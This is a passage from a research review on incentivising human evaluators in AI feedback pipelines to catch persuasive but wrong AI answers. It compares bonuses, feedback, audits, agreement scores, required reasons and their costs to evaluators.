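Both special bonuses made people much less likely to accept the system's answer directly. However, some participants admitted that they chose to "solve" a photograph only to collect the bonus, and then gave the answer the system had already shown them. The second row overstates how often this happened, because a person who examines the photograph will also agree with the system when it is right.

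The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the very small p-values reported by Holstein and colleagues suggest. The overall gain was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, far below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Their analysis gave more weight to people with more precise results, and it seems to have treated those weights like additional participants. Even the gain of more than seven points on the photographs where people usually beat the system, about 0.25 standard deviations, would not reach the threshold. The drop in direct acceptance is large enough to pass it easily.

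### Prizes, penalties and deadlines

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a bonus in work much closer to an evaluator's. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with the suggested figure above it, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would get an extra £0.75 on top of the £1.95 everyone earned.

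The offer of a prize made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, that the prize may have been too small, or that few believed they could win it. If everyone had an equal chance, the prize was worth an average of 7.5p per person for the whole task.

The kinds of error people caught support the idea that they missed others because the task was difficult. They caught 82% of errors where the suggested figure was misspelled or invented, and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counts as an emission figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A prize gives people a reason to read the rules but doesn't make the rules easier to understand.

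Beck and colleagues also required some people to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These people marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the others in the raw comparison (68% against 66%) and about the same after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work thus mainly shifted response bias towards acceptance, as one would expect if people avoid the option that takes more effort.

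Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used larger sums and threatened people with losses. They recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first verdict, saw an AI system's verdict, and then made a final choice. The system was right on half of the reviews. All participants worked under three pay rules at different times:

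- They earned $0.50 for each right verdict.
- They earned $0.50 for each right verdict and lost $0.80 for each wrong one.
- They earned $0.50 for each right verdict, but only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people take more care. They spent 40% longer on their first verdict and 10% longer considering the advice. But their accuracy hardly changed, and those who started with the right verdict became somewhat less likely to keep it when the system disagreed.

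Without help, people are right about these reviews only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so thinking harder gave them little basis for questioning the advice. After two practice reviews, they also got no feedback. A worried person who cannot tell which verdict is right may well find a second opinion more attractive.

The deadline did more harm. People spent about 30 seconds on each review when they were untimed, but only about 20 when they had a 30-second limit. Their accuracy fell, and one participant said they "just went with" the AI system's decision in the timed part.

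*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested smaller gains and losses. In three of its experiments, a total of 2,508 people were each asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say that they did not know. Some had access to advice from a language model, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen questions the model could not answer. Some people earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while others had no money at stake.

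| People with access to AI advice | Right answers, without and with stakes | "I don't know", without and with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once, advice on request | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Stakes repeated before every question, advice on request | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Stakes repeated before every question, advice shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

When people had to request the advice, those with money at stake did so less often. In one experiment, they asked about 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3. But access to advice still affected whether people admitted ignorance far more than money did. When stakes were repeated, people answered "I don't know" 41% of the time if no advice was available and 8% of the time if they could ask for it.

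These experiments can't show whether paying people made them better at telling good advice from bad. Almost none of the language model's advice was good, so someone who simply ignored it all would have appeared better at judging it.

### Pay and immediate feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave participants a mix of right and wrong advice on seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. A well-known puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the ball costs five.

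Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. For each puzzle, the researchers decided at random whether it would give the right answer or confidently present the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Participants answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly without a chatbot, 71.0% when one was available and was right, and 31.5% when one was available and was wrong.

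In another experiment with 450 people, some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and saw immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonuses nor the feedback. The next table covers the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Following the chatbot's advice counts as accepting it, and d′ and c are calculated from the published percentages.

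| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Bonuses and immediate feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Participants with bonuses and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as those without (42.3% against 20.0%) and followed right advice slightly more. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was about four times as high, while their response bias, or general tendency to accept or reject advice, differed much less. These figures are rough because they pool many people and leave out puzzles that people solved without asking for advice.

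People given bonuses and feedback most likely used their own work on the puzzles to tell the chatbot's right advice from its wrong advice. If feedback had only taught them that the chatbot was often wrong, they should have followed all its advice less, including the right answers. Many people could evidently solve more of the puzzles than they usually bothered to. On the one puzzle they did without the chatbot, people with bonuses and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others.

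Even so, people given both bonuses and feedback followed more than half of the wrong advice. People in this experiment were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right. Shaw and Nave always gave bonuses and feedback together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

A separate experiment with 485 people tested a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was available, the limit lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%. People with the limit followed right advice less often than those without it (67.4% against 80.3%) but followed wrong advice almost as often (72.3% against 74.6%). The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, and the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Still, there was no sign that time pressure made people more selective.

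### Why some of these methods worked

The experiments on pay differ in what they rewarded and in what people could check the advice against.

| Experiment | What the motivated group got | What people could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | A prize for the top 10% | The table and written rules | No meaningful change |
| Haduong and Smith | A penalty for each wrong verdict | Their own impression of a review | More time spent, little change in accuracy |
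| Marcoccia and colleagues | A gain or loss for each answer | Their memory of a film | Somewhat more right answers |
| Holstein and colleagues | A bonus for solving photographs where the AI system was unsure | The photograph | Much less direct acceptance, uncertain gain in accuracy |
| Shaw and Nave | A gain for each right answer, with immediate feedback | Their own reasoning | Better at telling right advice from wrong |

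Whether people can check the advice seems to matter most. The puzzles contained everything people needed to find the answer, and money and feedback helped more of them find it. The hotel reviews contained little that people could use to check the advice, so they spent more time for almost no benefit. In the accountability experiments in simulated cockpits, people could check the advice easily because the gauges were always right and could be read at a glance.

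But with the emissions tables, the bonus had no effect even though people could check the advice. They were competing for a prize that only one in ten would win, and they learned the outcome only after the whole task. Shaw and Nave's participants could earn something on every puzzle and knew at once whether they had. An evaluator who finds out within ten seconds that she accepted a bad suggestion can connect the mistake with what she did, which she can't do if all she learns, at the end of the month, is that she did not make the top 10%.

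The reward also has to favour the behaviour an organiser wants. Paying people for right answers gives them a reason to check the machine's advice only if checking improves their chances enough to justify the effort. Paying them to disagree with the machine would reward pointless disagreement. In the photograph experiment, paying people to work without the machine led some to pretend they had done so.

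These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the experiments also differed in task, payment, participants and how often the advice was wrong. A stronger test would use the same task for every group and give each group bonuses alone, feedback alone, both or neither.

### From a gauge to a long argument

Someone who doubts an aid in a cockpit can look at a gauge, but an evaluator who doubts a 2,000-word argument has to work out what to check. She may have to find the claim on which the conclusion depends, open its source and decide whether the conclusion follows. This takes much more effort, so $\lambda$ in Holstein and colleagues' formula is much larger. If the time a proper check takes is worth £2 to her and a right verdict earns her £4 more than a wrong one, she does best to accept a suggested verdict even if it is almost 50 percentage points less reliable than her own.

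An argument can also make checking less effective. When people check an automated aid against a gauge, the aid's errors don't change the reading, and rereading the aid's instruction doesn't make it more convincing. But an evaluator judging a long answer often has to rely on the facts chosen for that answer. The harder she studies it, the more of its reasons she takes in, including any that are made up. People using Shaw and Nave's chatbot could ignore its short explanations and solve the puzzle from scratch, but few evaluators could write their own legal opinion before judging one.

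In most of these experiments, people could also replace bad advice with their own answer, but an evaluator comparing two long AI answers has to choose one of them.

Immediate feedback is also harder to provide, and even on audit items it would need to include more than the word "incorrect". A person told this after a short puzzle can recheck a few lines of arithmetic, but after twenty minutes with a long argument she needs to know which step failed and how she could have noticed it. Otherwise she may just trust the next argument less.

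## Choosing and combining the levers in a human feedback pipeline

Most projects already check their evaluators' work, so using these levers will usually mean changing an existing system. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the standard checks: measuring how often evaluators agree, planting tasks with known answers, or writing contracts based on comparisons between one person's labels and another's. If the labels fall short, organisers retrain the evaluators or discard the labels. Each of these checks makes evaluators accountable to somebody, whether or not the organiser intended it.

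### Checks that projects already use

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that technical reports on AI systems often give only partial reasons, or none, for how their developers collected ratings. Public datasets come with fuller accounts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers from over 6,400 people. Three to five people judged each pair of answers and gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use an AI system. For each pair, the team kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

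*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries chose the answers they personally preferred. They began with ten training tasks. Attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant, made up 9.4% of the training tasks. If the request was for a school science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about a Mediterranean cruise. The participants explained every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality.

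Some projects add senior review. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), team members reviewed each answer, and an AI model scored it for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Team leads then reviewed the low-scoring answers again, so a wrong answer that was clear and complete would get no extra attention. The project kept only examples on which its experts could agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset labelled by PhD students, likewise lost 15% of its samples to disagreement.

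These checks are better at catching carelessness than mistakes caused by persuasive answers. An evaluator could pass nearly all of them by reading quickly, choosing the answer most people would choose and writing a sensible sentence about it.

### Recruiting and instructing

People with a stake in the answers, such as a pharmacist whose hospital will use the system, are easiest to find during recruitment, when an organiser can also test ability. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of image preferences, candidates had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass such a test 0.6% of the time. But someone who is right 70% of the time would pass it 24% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time would fail it 37% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, that pass rate would fall to 16% and that failure rate to 9%. Even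 a long test measures only how people perform when they know they are being tested.

Attitudes to AI may matter too. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions tables, attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. The researchers measured these attitudes with six questions a week before the task, and any organiser could do the same. But attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. A pool of only sceptics might also reject too many answers when most are right.

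The instructions then tell evaluators whose standard to apply. Coyne distinguishes three roles for evaluators: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, and deciding with some authority of their own because they represent the public. OpenAI told the evaluators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such wording leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. An evaluator who is unsure will probably try to guess what her reviewer wants, which makes accountability less useful. It is easy to tell her that she is judging whether the answer is true and that the company has no preferred verdict.

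The Community Alignment instructions partly hid the audience's views by telling people not to consider "what you think the company or others might value". They also asked people to talk to the AI system about something that was important to them or represented their values. That suited a project collecting opinions, but on a factual project it would encourage the biased thinking that comes with value-relevant involvement. People read that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content", a stake about as remote as an exam ten years away.

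Instructions can come to differ when several firms manage the evaluators. In the Nvidia dataset, evaluators managed by Scale AI tended to give strong verdicts, while those managed by Translated more often called one answer slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training encouraged strong judgments, though Translated's items may have been easier. Giving both groups some of the same items would show whether the items explain the difference.

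A warning also belongs at this stage. If the warning has only made people suspicious, their response criterion (c) will rise on the audit items while their sensitivity (d′) stays the same.

### Assigning and judging

Collecting many labels per item divides both the responsibility and the money among more people. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, argue that repeated labelling raises costs and lowers workers' wages. It can also leave each worker less time. If an organiser has $10 to spend on an item and pays $40 an hour, one evaluator can have fifteen minutes, or five can have three minutes each, which was the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

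For factual items, it therefore works best to have one named person label each item and someone else label a random sample without seeing the first labels, as suggested earlier. If this arrangement fails, the two labels will often disagree, and an expert will find that many of the disagreements come from slips a second reader would have caught.

The judging procedure matters as well as the number of judges. The guidelines for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* set a reading order because annotators tended to decide after skimming the first few paragraphs. Annotators had to note what the request called for, read one report in full and then the other, compare the two on four dimensions, and only then choose. The organisers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any pair finished in under three minutes.

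This order delays commitment, which should help if the evaluator also expects a review, since accountability led to more complex thought only in people who had not yet taken a position. Its main drawback is that it takes longer. People can also leave a page open while doing something else, so if times increase but d′ does not change, the organiser should suspect that evaluators are not really following the reading order.

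Evaluators who work with an AI assistant should form a view before they see its suggestion. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that makes reviewers finish their own assessment, then shows it beside the AI's. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026), a person supplies the criteria and the AI system applies them. For example, someone reading about the demand for avocados might highlight a passage on criminal groups in Mexico and note why it matters. The system turns the note into a question and checks every answer for that information. It can't add its own criteria, so each criterion can be traced to something a person did.

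People using this tool also sort each piece of information into "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The last category, for wrong or irrelevant content, gives them a reason to look for flaws. But they choose the criteria while reading AI answers, and a persuasive answer may affect what they consider important. Dietz recommends showing the answers in random order without naming the systems, which would remove favouritism but not the influence of a persuasive argument. Both tools are sensibly designed, but their creators have not yet tested whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

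### Giving reasons

The best evidence on written reasons comes from studies of people rating search results. *Why Is That Relevant?* proposed that raters support each rating with a short passage copied from the web page. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) analysed 10,000 such judgments and found that requiring a passage made ratings more reliable and reduced the need for expert answers. They also found that giving a passage took almost no extra time once people had some experience.

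Requiring people to copy a passage may have helped because they had to find it first. For the method to work on AI answers, an evaluator should copy from something outside the answer, such as the page it cites, because a persuasive wrong answer is full of passages that support its conclusion.

*ER-Test* (2022) reported less encouraging results. It paid people $0.25 to label an item and $0.35 to label it and mark the words that explained the label. Agreement between labelers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 without explanations and 0.70 with them. The gap is small, and agreement does not measure accuracy, but adding explanations raised the cost by 40% without making people more consistent with each other.

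People required to give reasons can also write meaningless ones. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined an existing collection of reasons for answers to common-sense questions. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] appeared as the reason for 119 of 1,221 items (9.7%) and seemed valid for only one of them. Software can easily find repeated sentences but will have more trouble detecting reasons written by a chatbot, which Community Alignment's organisers also looked for.

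Timing matters too, because people who expect a review tend to defend a choice they have already made. After choosing, annotators on the research-report project wrote one to three sentences giving their main reason, and the organisers used these sentences only for auditing.

Suppose a freelance translator is comparing two answers about whether she must register for sales tax. If a comment box appears after she chooses, she might write "A is more detailed and gives the exact threshold". If the software instead asks for the strongest objection to each answer before she chooses, she might write "A: is this threshold still current?" and "B: doesn't say what counts as turnover", and the first objection gives her something to look up. An organiser can see whether the boxes are working by comparing the objections with the errors in audit items. If people usually object to the length or layout of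 answers that contain factual errors, they are filling in the boxes without checking the facts.

### Agreement as an audience

Giving a reason can also protect an evaluator who is right when the official answer is wrong. McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues (2017) note in *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* that a rationale lets workers defend an answer that differs from the expected one. Many projects score people only by agreement, so workers have no chance to do this.

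OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were training InstructGPT to match their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they leaned towards rejecting anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter annotators by agreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% among OpenAI's early annotators and 63% among Anthropic's. OpenAI had selected annotators partly for agreeing, so its higher rate does not show that they were more accurate.

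A rater who knows that her score depends on agreement with other raters is accountable to an audience whose views she can guess. In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people in that position moved towards the audience's opinion. The rater can score well by predicting which answer the others will like, and she can often predict that they will like a polished wrong answer without checking anything in it.

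In the earlier example of shared errors, one task in five fooled all three evaluators, and each was right 72% of the time. Suppose a fourth evaluator, who is always right, joins them. She would agree with any given colleague only 72% of the time, while her colleagues would agree with each other about 86% of the time, because they are all wrong on the same fifth of the tasks. A project that removed anyone who agreed with colleagues less than 75% of the time would remove only the evaluator who never makes an error.

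Discarding outlying labels has the same effect on a smaller scale. If four people prefer answer A and a fifth, who opened the source, prefers B, Nvidia's rule deletes the fifth label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's reported agreement of 0.89, on a scale similar to the one above, was calculated after the team had removed outliers and disputed pairs. Agreement also overstates quality when everyone has seen the same AI suggestion, because people then copy the same mistakes, as Beck and colleagues describe.

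Economists have tried to design agreement scores that reward honest effort, a method known as peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under fairly natural conditions, combining such scores with spot checks requires at least as many checks as using spot checks alone. People can agree without effort by all reporting the same easily noticed feature, such as which answer is longer. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) qualifies this result, citing simulations in which agreement scores responded to effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided that people were already working fairly hard. Holstein and colleagues mention a study in which paid workers judged more accurately when asked to consider their peers' answers.

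Agreement scores may therefore be useful where no shared cue tempts evaluators toward the same wrong answer, as in counting the objects in a photograph. Coyne accepts agreement as a check on facts, but considers it inappropriate when evaluators represent the public's varied preferences. When evaluators disagree about a persuasive AI answer, it is better to investigate why. The organiser could ask the person in the minority what she found, and pay her extra if an expert confirms it.

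### What an audit has to pay

Audits can reward accuracy directly, but the incentive may be weaker than it looks. An evaluator who cares only about money gains from taking extra care when

$$\text{audit rate} \times \text{bonus} \times \text{gain in the chance of passing} > \text{cost of the care}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that reading an item carefully takes effort an evaluator values at $1.50, the organiser audits 10% of items, and care raises her chance of a right verdict from 75% to 90%. The bonus for passing an audit must exceed $100 to make care worthwhile, since $0.10 \times 0.15 \times \$100 = \$1.50$. A careless evaluator already passes most audits, so a small bonus mainly rewards luck.

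If a reviewer also judges her reasoning, and care raises her chance of passing from 30% to 90%, a bonus of just over $25 is enough. The organiser also pays less overall. A careful evaluator earns an average of $9 per item in bonuses under the first scheme and $2.25 under the second. If each review takes fifteen minutes of an $80-an-hour expert's time, reviewing a tenth of the items adds $2 per item, which brings the second scheme's total to $4.25.

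Auditing more items allows smaller bonuses without lowering the average payout. With half of the items audited, the first scheme needs a bonus of $20, and the average payout is still $9 per item. Most people would probably prefer frequent small bonuses to rare large ones, so auditing more items may motivate them more for the same money.

The saving from judging the reasoning depends on reviewers being able to recognise good reasoning. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by language models changed how plausible people considered answers to common-sense questions. The participants had university degrees and near-perfect approval records on the recruitment site. If a careless evaluator could pass 75% of reviews with a fluent paragraph, taking care would again raise her chance of passing by only 15 points, and would add less than 40 cents to what she could expect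 from a $25 bonus. Reviewers should open the source she says she checked before they read her account of it.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a bonus for evaluators who pass a test made up of audit items, called golden questions. With more audit items, the test measures effort more precisely, and an evaluator who knows this can reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. In the model, a longer test therefore brings smaller improvements than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

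They conclude that audit items need clear answers and must look like ordinary work, and they recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. In a test with 90 people, disguised items separated accurate evaluators from inaccurate ones better than obvious items, such as an instruction to select the first option. This shows that disguised items work well for identifying careful people, but not that a bonus made anyone more careful.

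Liu and colleagues' method of finding audit items is risky for this purpose. They choose the pairs on which a reward model's predictions are most confident, because people's choices usually match those predictions. With a persuasive wrong answer, both the reward model's prediction and most people's judgment may be confidently wrong. The audit would then penalise the evaluator who found the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the chosen pairs, but for persuasive answers those experts would need to check the facts from scratch.

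Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examine audits in which an expert labels the same items as the evaluator. Let $\eta$ be the share of items she judges carefully, with guesses on the rest. If careful evaluators prefer the first answer with probability $p$ and experts do so with probability $p_e$, her chance of agreeing with the expert is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

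On close calls, an annotator's rate of agreement with the expert hardly depends on her effort. If a careful annotator and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing answer A over answer B, they agree 58% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees with the expert 56.4% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 5,900 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both chances are 95%, it would need about 120. On three real datasets with many close calls, the researchers calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items per person. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert checking could hire the experts to do the labelling.

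One alternative is to show evaluators some items twice and check whether they give the same answer. Suppose a careful person agrees with herself 95% of the time. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the items would agree with themselves 86% of the time, and it would take about 70 repeated items to tell the two apart. However, repetition can't expose reliance on a surface cue, because a person who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

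Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those people may have been careless, while others may have had no settled opinion to report.

In the model by Liu and colleagues, bonuses that rise with each passed check also do better than a single pass mark. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the company's loss from not directly seeing effort to about a quarter under the rising bonus, and to a little under half under the pass mark. Both models assume that evaluators weigh only effort against pay, which leaves out pride, curiosity and the wish to look competent.

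### Feedback that uses up audit items

Evaluators can also learn from audit items if they get an explanation of each error soon afterwards. But they can pass the explanation on to colleagues, so the organiser has to retire the item fairly quickly. If an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to write an item and its explanation, the item costs $0.50 per evaluator if 200 people see it before it is retired, or $5 if only 20 do.

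The organiser can give evaluators feedback on some items and never on others. If scores rise only on the items with feedback, evaluators are learning those particular items or sharing the answers.

### A warning and a duty to name the weakest step

Some levers may make up for each other's faults. A warning makes people doubt an answer but doesn't tell them where to look. An organiser could therefore also require each evaluator to name the weakest step in each argument before choosing. Every argument has a weakest step, so naming one doesn't commit the evaluator to rejecting the answer. She would then say whether the conclusion still holds if that step is wrong, and what she did to check the step.

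Suppose one answer claims that a town's new speed cameras reduced accidents by a third. An evaluator who has read only a warning may distrust the figure because it sounds impressive. If she is also asked to identify the answer's weakest step, she may notice that it compares one unusually bad year with the next. If the other answer makes a smaller claim based on ten years of records, she then has a reason other than tone to prefer it.

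The duty could fail if people settle on an all-purpose weakness, such as "needs more sources", or give too much weight to a real but minor fault. Audit items can reveal both problems because the organiser knows where the error is and which right answers have harmless flaws. To test whether the warning adds anything, the organiser should give some evaluators the duty alone, some the warning alone, some both and some neither.

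Sole responsibility and review also seem to work well together, since one person can explain a verdict better than a group of three who voted. Adding a personal stake to a review is riskier, given the experiment in which students with a stake paid less attention to argument strength when they also expected a discussion. The worst combination is probably an agreement score with required reasons, because it would encourage evaluators to guess the popular verdict and then practise defending it.

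Every added step takes time. If a task allows ten minutes, and the warning, two objections and a written reason take five, the evaluator has half as long to read. Unless the organiser extends the limit, evaluators may make worse judgments even if they are more motivated.

### Buying knowledge, time or tools instead

The second audit scheme costs $4.25 per item. At $40 an hour, the same money would buy more than six extra minutes per item, which would triple the time for someone who now has three. The extra time could well be worth more than the audits, because deadlines lowered accuracy in the experiments with hotel reviews and with puzzles.

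Expertise helps more than motivation when evaluators would miss the error no matter how long they looked. Nvidia required a relevant degree for its science items and work experience for its programming items. Wang and colleagues note that leading AI companies still hire specialists even though they have the strongest models. Experts can also be persuaded, but they have more knowledge to check an argument against.

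Software can make checking easier, for example by showing the cited page beside the claim, running a program on unusual inputs, or listing every figure that appears in an answer but not in its source. In Holstein and colleagues' model, this reduces the effort of working independently, and so makes people less tempted to accept whatever the machine suggests. They also cite evidence that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort makes a difference.

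A small pilot could show whether evaluators lack time, tools, skill or motivation. The organiser would give the same difficult items to ordinary evaluators under normal conditions, to others with no time limit, to others with better tools, and to experts. If extra time removes most errors, the evaluators lacked time. If only the experts do well, reminders and reviews will mostly make the others anxious. The levers look most promising when evaluators do much better in a pilot than in their daily work, with the same time and tools.

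### What the evaluators bear

An extra step lowers hourly pay if the price per item stays the same. Someone who earns $3 for a five-minute item makes $36 an hour. If writing a reason adds two minutes, that falls to about $26. The organiser may then lose the people with the best alternatives, who are often the most skilled. New steps are also harder for some people. Evaluators over 55 had so much trouble with the Community Alignment software that staff had to help them by video call.

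Audits also affect job security. Community Alignment's organisers removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks, and during training two failed attention tests were enough for removal. That rule is reasonable when the wrong answers are about cruises and recipes, but it would be harsh with difficult audit items. A careful evaluator who gets 5% of them wrong has a 60% chance of failing at least two in 40.

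Fear of dismissal works like a very large penalty and may lead evaluators to choose the answer easiest to defend. An organiser can reduce this pressure by basing dismissal decisions on many items, letting evaluators appeal with evidence, and using early failures to train them. These protections also improve the data, since evaluators who can disagree without fearing for their job are more likely to report an error that everyone else has missed.

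The following table compares the main options for factual ratings.

| Option | Feasibility | Evidence | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving evaluators a stake in the answer | Low for most items, higher when they will use the answer | Good for students judging simple arguments, indirect for AI ratings | Matching people with questions | They favour the answer they want |
| Making one person responsible | High | Fairly good for effort, indirect for accuracy | Low, and may save money | Nobody catches a slip |
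| Review by someone whose views are unknown | Moderate | Mixed, and dependent on the conditions | Reviewers' time, evaluators' stress | Fluent defences of wrong verdicts |
| Pay for accuracy on audit items, with feedback | Moderate | Promising for short puzzles, uncertain for long arguments | Bonuses, expert answers and replacement items | Effort stops at the pass mark |
| General warning about persuasion | High | Good for reducing persuasion, poor for improving discrimination | Very low | More right answers rejected |
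| Naming objections before choosing | High | Indirect, from search ratings and accountability experiments | A few minutes per item | Stock phrases |
| Scoring agreement with colleagues | High | Mixed, and weakest where errors are shared | Low | Penalises the one person who finds the error |
| More time, expertise or checking tools | Depends on the budget | Good where time or knowledge is lacking | Often high | Little gain if people still skim |
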